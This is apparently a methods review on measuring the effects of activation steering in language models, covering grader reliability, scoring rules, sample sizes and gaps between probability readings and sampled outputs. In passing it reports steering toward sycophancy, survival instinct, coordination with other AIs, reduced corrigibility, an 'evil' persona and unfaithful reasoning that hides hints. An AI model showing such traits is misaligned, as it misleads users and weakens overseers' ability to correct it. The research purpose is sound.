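Strong steering can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense, and the measured rate of the behavior can depend on whether such outputs are counted. Suppose 40 of 100 steered outputs are coherent and 30 of those show the behavior. The rate is 75 percent among coherent outputs but 30 percent among all outputs. The 30 percent figure is how often a user would get a coherent output with the behavior, so it is safer to report as the main result, along with the share of incoherent outputs.

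Wang and colleagues build this rule into their score. For each output $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if it shows the behavior and $c_i$ be 1 if it is coherent. The score is the average of $g_i c_i$ when steering is meant to produce the behavior, and the average of $(1 - g_i)\,c_i$ when it is meant to remove it. Without $c_i$ in the second case, a broken model would get a high score, because nonsense contains no refusals.

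Researchers also need a rule for missing grades. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, the grader declined to rate any outputs at some of the strongest steering settings. Dropping such outputs from an average would raise the coherence score where the text is worst. Researchers can give them the lowest coherence grade or have a person read them, as long as they decide which in advance.

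Filtering prompts beforehand is less risky but can still distort a comparison. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and steered them to mention the hint in their reasoning. They kept only questions on which the unsteered output was coherent. Steering then raised the share of broken outputs by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Any small disturbance could have caused some of that rise, because the filter had removed the questions on which the unsteered output was broken.

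Truncation matters most for behaviors that appear late, such as a warning at the end of an answer. Wu and colleagues cut outputs at 128 tokens and told the grader to ignore incompleteness when judging fluency. That instruction is reasonable for fluency, but the grader will still miss a concept that would have appeared after the cutoff. The token limit should be high enough for most outputs to end naturally, and the report should give the share that were cut off.

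### Scoring behavior and quality together

AxBench grades every output three times. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the output includes the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

where $C$, $I$ and $F$ are the concept, instruction and fluency scores, and $O$ is 0 if any of them is 0. An output with scores of 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 1.33. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses the arithmetic mean of a concept score and a coherence score, which gives half marks to nonsense that is full of the concept.

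Wu and colleagues separated the scores because, when asked a single combined question, the grader usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the output followed the instruction. They added a fluency score because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction. Asking the grader to explain its score before giving the number worked much better than asking for the number alone.

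The three scores have to be combined for each output before averaging across outputs. Suppose half of the outputs are relevant nonsense that expresses the concept (2, 2, 0) and half are good answers without it (0, 2, 2). The harmonic mean of each output's scores is 0, so the overall average is also 0. If the researcher averages each column first, the means are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though every output scored 0.

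#### The comparison with prompting

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 chat models from Google. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed that instruction before each request. Prompting averaged an overall score of 0.894. The best steering method, which learns its vector by training, scored 0.543. Steering with the difference between mean activations, the same idea as in contrastive activation addition, scored 0.239.

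These averages also put bounds on how often each method succeeded. An output with no zeros has an overall score between 1 and 2, so the share of such outputs is between half the average and the average. That share is 45 to 89 percent for prompting and 12 to 24 percent for the difference of means. The ranges do not overlap, so prompting more often produced usable outputs that included the concept.

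Later work has narrowed some of the gaps. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reexamined sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features and had scored only 0.165. With a better procedure for choosing and labeling features, the autoencoders came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The result for prompting has held up better. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the same two models, and no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. However, these concepts are mostly topics or kinds of wording, which are easy to request in a prompt, so the ranking may not hold for behaviors that a model resists when asked.

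#### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training checkpoints. They sampled ten outputs for each of 20 neutral prompts. GPT-4.1-mini gave each output two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. They measured the effect of steering as the rise in the average trait score.

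The two scores can differ sharply. One steered output scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence, because it began with advice to kill people and then drifted into an unrelated story about a shooting. On the trait score alone, it would have been one of the vector's best results.

A 0–100 scale records finer differences than a yes/no verdict, but its average is harder to interpret. An average of 50 can mean that every output shows the trait moderately, or that half show it fully and half not at all. Reporting the share of outputs above a threshold chosen in advance distinguishes these cases. The scale also has a ceiling. In *PERSONA* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini rated one trait at 93.5 without steering and at 93.7 and 92.7 with strengths of +1 and +2. These scores are too close to 100 to show whether the vector strengthened the trait.

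### Graders that average over their own probabilities

A language-model grader also has a probability distribution over the grades it might give, and some researchers use the whole distribution instead of one sampled grade. If the grader gives grade $k$ the probability $p_k$, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k k\, p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) averages in this way over the whole numbers from 0 to 100 to make the scores more stable. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the grader's 20 most likely tokens. Both papers describe the weights as logits, but the weights must be probabilities to give an expected grade, since logits can be negative. *Genesis Steering* (2026) takes the label from the grader's probabilities for the letters of the possible verdicts, without having the grader write anything.

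This removes the randomness of the grader's own sampling, but not any bias it has or the randomness of the steered model, whose outputs the researcher still has to sample. The grader also answers immediately, without writing an explanation, and AxBench found that explanations improve grades. A researcher who wants both the explanation and the probabilities can let the grader write its explanation first and then read the probabilities of the grades.

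### How reliable the graders are

Language-model graders do best on behaviors with obvious signs. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o and a person agreed on 248 of 250 verdicts about refusals, and disagreed only on whether two refusals were partial or full. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports 94 percent accuracy in classifying outputs as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted.

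Model graders and humans agree less when the question is a matter of degree. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human annotators on 100 outputs from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Claude and the annotators agreed on 99 percent of outputs for sentiment, 97 percent for topic, 89 percent for formality and 73 percent for fluency on a five-point scale. The lower agreement on fluency matters for steering because that score should show when a vector is too strong.

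Raw agreement can also be misleading. If only 5 percent of outputs show a behavior, a grader that always answers "no" is right 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa has the opposite weakness when nearly all outputs get the same label. The two human annotators in *Steering Without Breaking* agreed on 98 percent of sentiment labels, yet their kappa was close to zero. If each of them gives 99 percent of outputs the same label, chance alone produces 98 percent agreement. A validation sample should therefore contain many outputs of each kind, even if the behavior is rare in use.

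The lowest agreement comes from *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies steering toward human values. Two language-model graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.39, and people agreed with the grader at 0.51. Human choices still favored the same method as the automatic scores. On questions about the intended value, people chose the steered response over the unsteered one 33 percent of the time for one method and 15 percent for another. This can happen because random errors on single outputs largely cancel in an average over many.

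People disagree with each other too, so a grader that disagrees with a person is not always wrong. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two language models and three people rate the safety of 80 samples. On reasoning text, a language model and a person gave the same rating 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two people. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that graders and people agreed 82 percent of the time on whether steering had made a reasoning strategy more explicit.

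#### Weak spots in the validation

Many studies check their grader on easy cases. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that people agreed with the grader on 91 percent of pairs, but in each pair the grader had scored one output below 20 and the other above 70. This agreement confirms that the grader can tell a strong trait from an absent one, but it is only weak evidence that a rise from 35 to 45 is real. *Steering at the Source* checked trait scores only on pairs of highly coherent outputs, so its near-perfect agreement does not cover the partly incoherent text that strong steering produces. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with one person on 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nguyen and colleagues state that they used one grader and did not validate it.

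*MetaSteer* also warns that steering research often uses the same model to generate and evaluate text. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that trained the steering methods and then graded the results, so methods that imitate its style might have an advantage. *Genesis Steering* avoids part of this problem by using a grader from a different model family than the steered models. It also compares the grader with a trained classifier and a simple text-matching rule, and reports agreement (kappa) of 0.68 to 0.76.

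Using a second grader shows how much the result depends on the choice of grader. Eshraghi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether steered responses were better than unsteered ones. The two graders' estimates for the same method differed by up to 5 percentage points, but they agreed on which methods preserved quality best. A very small grader may be unusable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues got similar response curves from several instruction-tuned graders but unreliable ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning.

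When a program can check the behavior, it is the better grader. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) chose behaviors that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in lowercase or in three sentences. They could therefore test 1,000 prompts for every combination of behaviors, with over a million checks per model. They still needed a language model to judge the quality of the answers.

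#### What grading errors do to the result

Suppose a grader recognizes the behavior in a share $a$ of the outputs that show it, and wrongly reports it in a share $b$ of those that do not. If the true rate is $R$, the measured rate is

$$R_{\text{measured}} = aR + b(1 - R)$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.05$, a true rise from 10 to 15 percent appears as a rise from 13.5 to 17.75 percent. The measured change is the real change multiplied by $a - b$, here 0.85. This makes the test less sensitive but does not create an effect.

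The greater danger is that steering changes the error rates. If a vector makes the text stranger without changing the behavior, and the false-positive rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, the measured rate goes from 13.5 to 22.5 percent while the true rate stays at 10. To detect this, the researcher should have people grade a sample of outputs from each steering strength and estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for steered and unsteered text.

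### How many prompts and samples

The uncertainty in a sampled rate has two sources. Some prompts elicit the behavior more often than others, and the same prompt can give different outputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With $n$ independently chosen prompts and $K$ outputs for each, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{K}\right)$$

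Here $V_b$ is the variance of the behavior's probability across prompts, and $V_w$ is the average variance of single verdicts within a prompt. For yes/no verdicts with an overall rate $R$, they add up to $R(1-R)$.

Suppose the rate is 0.3 and the variance between prompts is 0.04. The variance within prompts is then $0.21 - 0.04 = 0.17$. The table gives the standard error for 100 prompts.

| Outputs per prompt | Standard error |
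|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.024 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.020 |

Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the second source of error, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.020 with these 100 prompts. Using exact probabilities reaches that limit without sampling, but only if the measured probabilities cover the whole behavior.

Adding prompts reduces both sources of error. One output from each of 500 prompts gives a standard error of 0.020, while the same number of outputs spread over 100 prompts, five from each, gives 0.027. Ten outputs from each of 20 prompts, the design that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, would give 0.053 here, which is worse than one output from each of 100 prompts. Repeated outputs are still useful for seeing how each prompt responds, but researchers must average them within prompts before computing the standard error, because treating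 all the outputs as independent would understate it.

The same applies to related prompts, such as paraphrases or the same question with its answer options in two orders. Miller treats each group of related prompts as a cluster when computing the standard error. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

#### Why greedy decoding does not remove the noise

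Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding to limit randomness from sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because it changes what the test measures. For example, if the probability of "true" in a true/false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and the rest into 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, greedy decoding also raises the average from 0.67 to 0.75.

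Greedy decoding can also hide a real effect of steering, because a rise in an answer's probability does not change the output until that answer becomes the most likely one.

#### Comparing steered and unsteered outputs

To detect a difference between two rates $R_1$ and $R_2$ from independent outputs, the number needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[R_1(1-R_1) + R_2(1-R_2)\right]}{(R_1 - R_2)^2}$$

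The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 10 percent rate from a 15 percent rate takes about 680 outputs per condition. Detecting the same true difference with the imperfect grader described above takes about 1,140. Measuring very rare behaviors takes so many outputs that simple sampling becomes impractical.

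Using the same prompts in both conditions helps, because the difficulty of each prompt partly cancels in the difference. Miller's formula for this paired design replaces the bracket with

$$V_d + \frac{V_{w,1}}{K_1} + \frac{V_{w,2}}{K_2}$$

where $V_d$ is the variance between prompts of the true change in probability. The next table assumes that the between-prompt variance is 0.02 in both conditions and that the two probabilities of each prompt have a correlation of 0.75. That makes $V_d$ equal to 0.01.

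| Design | Prompts | Outputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one output each | 683 | 683 |
| Same prompts, one output each | 589 | 589 |
| Same prompts, ten outputs each | 88 | 880 |
| Same prompts, exact probabilities | 32 | 0 |

Pairing helps relatively little when each prompt gets only one output, because most of the noise then comes from sampling. If good prompts are scarce, it is worth sampling ten outputs from each, even though this takes more outputs in total.

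Nguyen and colleagues report changes in both directions for each setting, which reveals noise that the net change alone would not show. With Gemma-3 12B on 139 difficult science questions, steering made the model start mentioning one hint in 22 percent of cases and stop mentioning it in 16 percent. The net gain of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. With only one greedy output per question, it is unclear whether the vector made the model more likely to mention the hint or just changed its outputs without favoring either direction. Sampling several outputs per question, with and without steering, would help distinguish these possibilities.

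### Models that reason before they answer

If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its answer depends on what that reasoning turns out to be. The probability that users will see answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is a complete piece of reasoning. The sum has far too many terms to compute. A researcher can instead sample $K$ pieces of reasoning from the steered model, read the probability of the answer after each one, and average the results.

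Forcing the model to answer immediately gives the probability of $a$ without reasoning. This distribution differs from the one after reasoning, and steering can affect the two differently. A vector may change the model's immediate answer, only for the reasoning to correct it, or it may leave the immediate answer unchanged and gradually redirect the reasoning. Reusing reasoning from the unsteered model has a similar flaw, because it leaves out the vector's effect on the reasoning.

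Averaging probabilities is more precise than counting final answers, and the gain is larger when the model is still undecided at the end of its reasoning. Suppose 60 percent of the sampled chains of reasoning favor answer A and 40 percent favor B. If the probability of A is 0.7 after reasoning that favors A and 0.3 after reasoning that favors B, averaging removes 85 percent of the variance that comes from counting. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it removes only 20 percent. Damani and colleagues found that models usually settle on an answer while reasoning, so the smaller gain is probably more typical. Counting answers is then almost as good, and Miller recommends sampling several outputs per question when the answer needs reasoning.

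Sometimes steering targets the reasoning itself. On general-knowledge questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3 12B raised the share of outputs that mentioned the hint from 62 to 89 percent. The share that chose the hinted answer rose only from 32 to 35 percent. Among the outputs that chose it, the share that failed to mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent. A score based only on final answers would have missed almost all of this effect. Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that mentioning a hint does not prove that it influenced the answer.

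### Access to token probabilities

Researchers need control over a model's activations to add a steering vector. If they run their own copy of the model, they can also read every token probability. Access to these probabilities becomes a problem when they steer a commercial model by prompt or use one as a grader. *Steering at the Source* obtained the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1-mini, which is enough when the possible answers are a few letters or digits. If an answer is missing from the list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed, but the exact value is unknown.

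Access to probabilities can differ between models and change over time, so a researcher should test the exact model version before designing a study around them. For a model that reasons, the researcher should also check that the interface returns probabilities for the answer that follows the reasoning. If it doesn't, the researcher has to estimate the answer's probability from repeated samples, and the variance formula gives the number of extra outputs needed.

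## How far probability shifts and sampled behavior agree

Steering usually moves a probability reading and a sampled score in the same direction. However, the size of one change poorly predicts the size of the other, and for some behaviors the directions differ. The evidence comes from researchers who measured both in models they had steered, edited or retrained.

### Forced choice and free text

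Raj steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making up facts). For each behavior, Raj chose a layer, then the strength that moved the renormalized probability of the answer matching the behavior furthest while keeping the estimated loss on three general tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The 109 distinct interventions moved the probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on new questions, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose them. Random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

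Raj then tested three of the behaviors in free text. Each model answered 24 open-ended prompts per behavior under greedy decoding, with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded every answer from 0 to 4 without being told which model or steering condition had produced it.

| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
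| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy followed the order the forced-choice results implied. Refusal fell with negative steering but did not rise with positive steering. Hallucination rose with steering in both directions, although negative steering should have made the models more factual.

Unfamiliar questions probably don't explain the hallucination result. Raj also tried those vectors on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the probability moved the right way in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. So the vectors worked on new questions as long as the model had two answers to choose from. General damage to the models is a possible cause. Across all seven behaviors, the interventions chosen under the 3-point limit raised perplexity,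 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 6.6 percent on Wikipedia text. A damaged model may make more mistakes whichever way the vector points, and a grader may count them as hallucinations.

Some freely generated answers also failed to finish within 4,096 tokens, a problem that a forced choice cannot reveal. This happened to at least one answer in 12 of the 288 sets of three matched answers, and Raj excluded those sets. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B. Seven occurred under negative refusal steering, affecting 29 percent of that model's refusal prompts, and five under positive hallucination steering.

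These free-text results are less certain than the forced-choice ones. Each behavior had only 24 different prompts, each model answered each one once per condition, and Raj did not check the grader against human judgments. The drop of 0.11 in refusal under positive steering could easily be noise.

Im and Li also measured both scores on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows the average probability of the matching letter under negative and positive steering, alongside the difference in GPT-4's 1-to-10 ratings of free text. One-boxing is one of the two choices in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

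| Behavior | Letter probability, negative to positive | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 23% to 88% | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility | 24% to 86% | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 14% to 69% | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 14% to 65% | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 22% to 62% | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 28% to 64% | 0.44 |
| One-boxing | 32% to 65% | 2.66 |

Every behavior moved in the intended direction on both scores, but the behaviors with larger probability shifts did not tend to have larger changes in rating. Refusal had the largest probability shift and almost the smallest change in rating, while one-boxing had the smallest shift and the largest change. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.46, although with seven behaviors this could be chance.

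The choice of score also affected which steering method looked better. On all seven behaviors, the mean-difference vector produced a wider range in forced choice than a vector taken from a trained classifier. In free text, the classifier's vector had the larger effect on corrigibility (7.58 against 2.28), survival instinct and wealth seeking. But the vectors and steering strengths also differed between the tests. For free text, Im and Li built new vectors from written answers and used strengths of +1 and −1, whereas they had tuned the forced-choice strengths between 0.5 and 3 in each direction.

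#### Vectors built for each format

A vector made from answer letters may be the wrong one for free text. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for the two formats and tested them on three models, including the 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B. For free text, they instructed the model to write answers showing the behavior or its opposite. They made one vector from the average activations over those answers and another from the activations just before the model began to write.

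The forced-choice score in the table is the share of 50 questions on which Qwen3.5-9B picked the matching answer. The free-text scores are average grades from GPT-4o-mini on 32 prompts, rescaled from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the score without steering and the score with steering at the best layer.

| Behavior | Forced choice | Free text, answer vector | Free text, prompt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
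| Myopia | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.39 to 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| Corrigibility | 0.32 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Hallucination | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.15 to 0.86 | 0.14 to 0.97 |
| Survival instinct | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.99 |
| Sycophancy | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.41 to 0.89 | 0.41 to 0.92 |

With a suitable vector, steering worked well in both formats. For sycophancy, the effect was much larger in free text than in forced choice, so weak steering in a forced choice does not mean that the behavior is hard to steer in general. Testing only the answer vector would have suggested that survival instinct barely responds to steering in free text, but the prompt vector raised it almost to the maximum.

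These results do not show whether a forced-choice score predicts free text, because no vector appears in both columns. To test that, a researcher has to score the same vector both ways, at the same layer and strength, as Raj did.

### Equal probability gaps, unequal choices

The two scores can disagree even when the vector, questions and options are the same. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) steered Qwen3-32B between short-term and long-term thinking, with its reasoning mode off. Each of 100 test prompts offered one short-term and one long-term option. Mráz and Shenk recorded which option the model chose in its written answer. They also computed the average log-probability per token of each option's text and subtracted the short-term value from the long-term one.

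For seven layers, they measured the gap between the best positive and the best negative steering strength on each score.

| Layer | Gap in log-probability per token | Gap in long-term choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.158 | 23.9 |
| 28 | 0.125 | 25.3 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 37.6 |
| 36 | 0.183 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 0.399 | 28.0 |
| 44 | 0.813 | 59.4 |
| 48 | 0.824 | 25.7 |

Layers 44 and 48 have almost the same log-probability gap, but steering at layer 44 changed more than twice as many choices. Steering at layer 32 also changed more choices than steering at layer 40, although layer 32's gap is less than half as large. Across the seven layers, the rank correlation between log-probability gap and number of changed choices is 0.46. It is 0.25 on a second set of 300 prompts without explicit time words. Choosing the layer by log-probability gap would select layer 48 on both sets, but steering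 at layer 44 changed more choices on both.

The per-token average may explain part of this. The first few tokens a model writes determine which option it gives, but the average counts every token equally. Suppose an option has ten tokens, and steering adds 0.9 to the log-probability of each of the last nine and nothing to the first. The average rises by 0.81, yet the model is no more likely to start writing that option. The shift at each token would test this explanation, but Mráz and Shenk do not report it. The scores may also come from different steering strengths, because they chose the best strength for each score separately.

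However, layer 44 was not the best layer for every kind of written answer. Mráz and Shenk also asked the model to choose between money now and a larger sum later, and calculated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model would wait. At layer 44, that multiple was 4.3 times as high under strong negative steering as under strong positive steering, the smallest ratio of the seven layers. The ratio was 7.2 at layer 48 and 13.8 at layer 32. Two sampled scores can therefore disagree as much as a sampled score and a probability reading do.

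#### Greedy, sampled and unreadable answers

Mráz and Shenk used greedy decoding to get the choices in the layer comparison, then repeated part of the test with five samples per prompt at temperature 0.8. The table gives their results for layer 44. A program read the choice from each answer, and the first two columns of results leave out answers it could not read.

| Steering strength | Long-term, greedy | Long-term, sampled | Unreadable, sampled |
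|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 33.7% | 40.6% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 76.8% | 74.3% | 6.6% |
| +128 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 12.2% |

The effect has the same direction under both settings, but the gap between the two extremes is 59 points with greedy decoding and 51 with sampling. Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect here because it always picks the more likely option, even when that option is only modestly more likely.

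Positive steering appears to raise the long-term rate by 17 points, but it also nearly doubles the small share of unparsed answers, which makes the size of the rise uncertain. If all the unparsed answers under positive steering were short-term choices and all those without steering were long-term, the rise would be about 4 points. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 23 points. Having a person read the unparsed answers would remove most of this uncertainty.

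### The first token and the written answer

The best-known measurement of this disagreement involves no steering and predates most of these steering studies. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. They checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the choice in the model's written answer. They used a classifier that was 99 percent accurate in testing to identify the written choice.

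On survey questions, the letter favored by Llama 2 7B's first-token probabilities differed from its written answer in 66 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the figures were 51 percent for the 7B model and 13 percent for the 70B model. Refusals were an important cause. The 7B model refused up to half of the survey questions, though its first-token probabilities still favored some letter, and it refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios. Much of the mismatch had other causes, such as replies that open with "Sure".

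For five of the six models, the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers fell as the prompt moved from a general request to an instruction to start with a letter. Adding an example to get clean letter answers could increase the mismatch by biasing the first-token probabilities toward the example's answer. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token probabilities of Llama 2 70B favored C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

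Average scores hid much of the disagreement. One Mistral 7B model scored 52.0 percent on MMLU by its written answers and 51.2 percent by first-token probabilities, but the two methods gave different answers to 15 percent of the questions. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that probabilities predict individual outputs.

These figures come from older models and should not be used as correction factors for current ones. They also describe unsteered models. If the mismatch stays the same under steering, part of it cancels when a researcher subtracts the unsteered model's score. It does not cancel if steering changes how often the model refuses or opens with a sentence, as steering with a refusal or politeness vector may well do.

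### Edited facts

Researchers in knowledge editing have measured how much each feature of a test contributes to the gap. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to three models and asked the models about the edited facts. The methods averaged about 96 percent on the usual test, but 39 percent (38.5 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat alone) when the models had to answer freely.

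The usual test uses teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens when checking whether it predicts the next one. The test also cuts the answer off at the correct answer's length and gives partial credit for each matching token. Yang and colleagues removed these features in steps, testing Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions. The averages below are calculated from their results for five methods and follow one path from the usual test to a realistic one.

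| Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual test, with the bare question | 0.97 |
| Add task instructions to the question | 0.80 |
| Let the model generate its own tokens | 0.61 |
| Have a language model grade the answer | 0.54 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 0.34 |

Teacher forcing accounts for 19 points on this path and cutting the output at the correct length accounts for 20, but these contributions depend on the order and the prompt. With the bare question, removing teacher forcing lowered the score by only 4 points, while letting the answer run on lowered it by 61. Many edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one wrote that April 1 ends at noon on April 2.

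The size of the drop varied widely between methods. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the editing method GRACE scored 0.98 in the usual test and 0.01 in free answers, while another, ROME, fell only from 0.96 to 0.59. The usual test alone would therefore have ranked GRACE above ROME, which did much better in free answers.

Researchers need teacher forcing to compute the exact probability of a whole string, but the score becomes misleading when they average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.9, the average is 0.9, but the probability of the complete answer is 0.59. Steering studies that report a per-token average for long answers have the same problem, and even the full product leaves out anything the model writes after the answer.

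### Preference training

Preference training allows a similar comparison for whole replies. The probability score is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply a higher likelihood than the rejected one. The sampled score is the win rate, or how often a judge prefers the model's output to another model's.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that popular preference-trained models had ranking accuracies below 60 percent on most common datasets. On one of these datasets, four models scored 40 to 42 percent with full likelihoods and 53 or 54 percent with per-token averages. People already used these models for their good replies, so poor likelihood ranking evidently did not prevent useful text.

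Ranking accuracy stays low because direct preference optimization (DPO) rewards a change, relative to the original model, in the ratio of the preferred reply's likelihood to the rejected reply's. If the rejected reply starts out 100 times as likely as the preferred one and training makes it only 5 times as likely, the loss falls greatly but the ranking is still wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked pairs at the point of lowest validation loss. Steering can likewise shift the log-odds a lot and still leave the unwanted answer more likely.

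Chen and colleagues then tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during training, using 500 sampled replies and GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose at first, but once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suggest that pushing the likelihood margin too far damages the general writing ability the model learned earlier. This resembles the damage from strong steering, although they did not test steering vectors.

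Later work includes examples of both agreement and disagreement. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), the proposed training methods improved the likelihood ranking of replies and achieved the highest win rates. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example in which the model with the better DPO loss (0.51 against 0.78) has the lower win rate over the original model (54 against 67 percent).

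A fall in the likelihood of preferred replies is also an ambiguous sign of how sampled behavior has changed. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, training on pairs of refusals made Llama 3 8B refuse less and cut Gemma 2B's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. But *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) cites evidence that a fall in likelihood need not make the output worse. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) points out that the fall is catastrophic only when the probability moves to replies with the opposite meaning.

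### Causes of disagreement

Several causes recur across these studies. The table gives the error each one usually produces and a way to check for it.

| Cause | Usual error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The probability reading overstates the effect | Ask the same questions with and without options |
| Renormalization | The probability reading overstates the effect | Report the answer mass |
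| Text after the answer | The probability reading overstates the effect | Let outputs run to their natural end |
| Text before the answer | The probability reading is too high or too low | Read the probability after the model's own opening words |
| Decoding settings | Sampling misses or exaggerates the effect | Sample again at temperature 1 without truncation |
| Grader | Sampling misses or exaggerates the effect | Have people grade outputs from every condition |

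**Answer format.** A vector built from answer letters can raise the probability of a letter without changing what the model writes in free text, as happened with the published refusal vector. Forced choice also lists the behavior as an option, whereas in free text the model has to come up with it. But forced choice can also understate what steering can do, as it did for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-9B.

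Raj's average gain of 0.124 is a change in the matching answer's probability after renormalizing over two answers, so it could be larger than the change in how often the model gives that answer.

Probability shifts and sampled behavior can disagree when a model writes text before its answer. Suppose a model replying freely starts with an answer letter 30 percent of the time and with a sentence 70 percent of the time. Steering raises the probability of answer A from 0.50 to 0.90 in replies that start with a letter, but leaves it at 0.50 in the others. Measured right after "Answer: (", the probability of A rises by 0.40, while the share of sampled replies that choose A rises by only 0.12. If steering affected only the replies that start with a sentence, the probability measured after "Answer: (" would not change.

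**Decoding settings.** With greedy decoding or a low top-p threshold, an answer can become more probable without appearing in the outputs, because it still ranks second. These settings also exaggerate a small probability shift when it is enough to change the output on many prompts.

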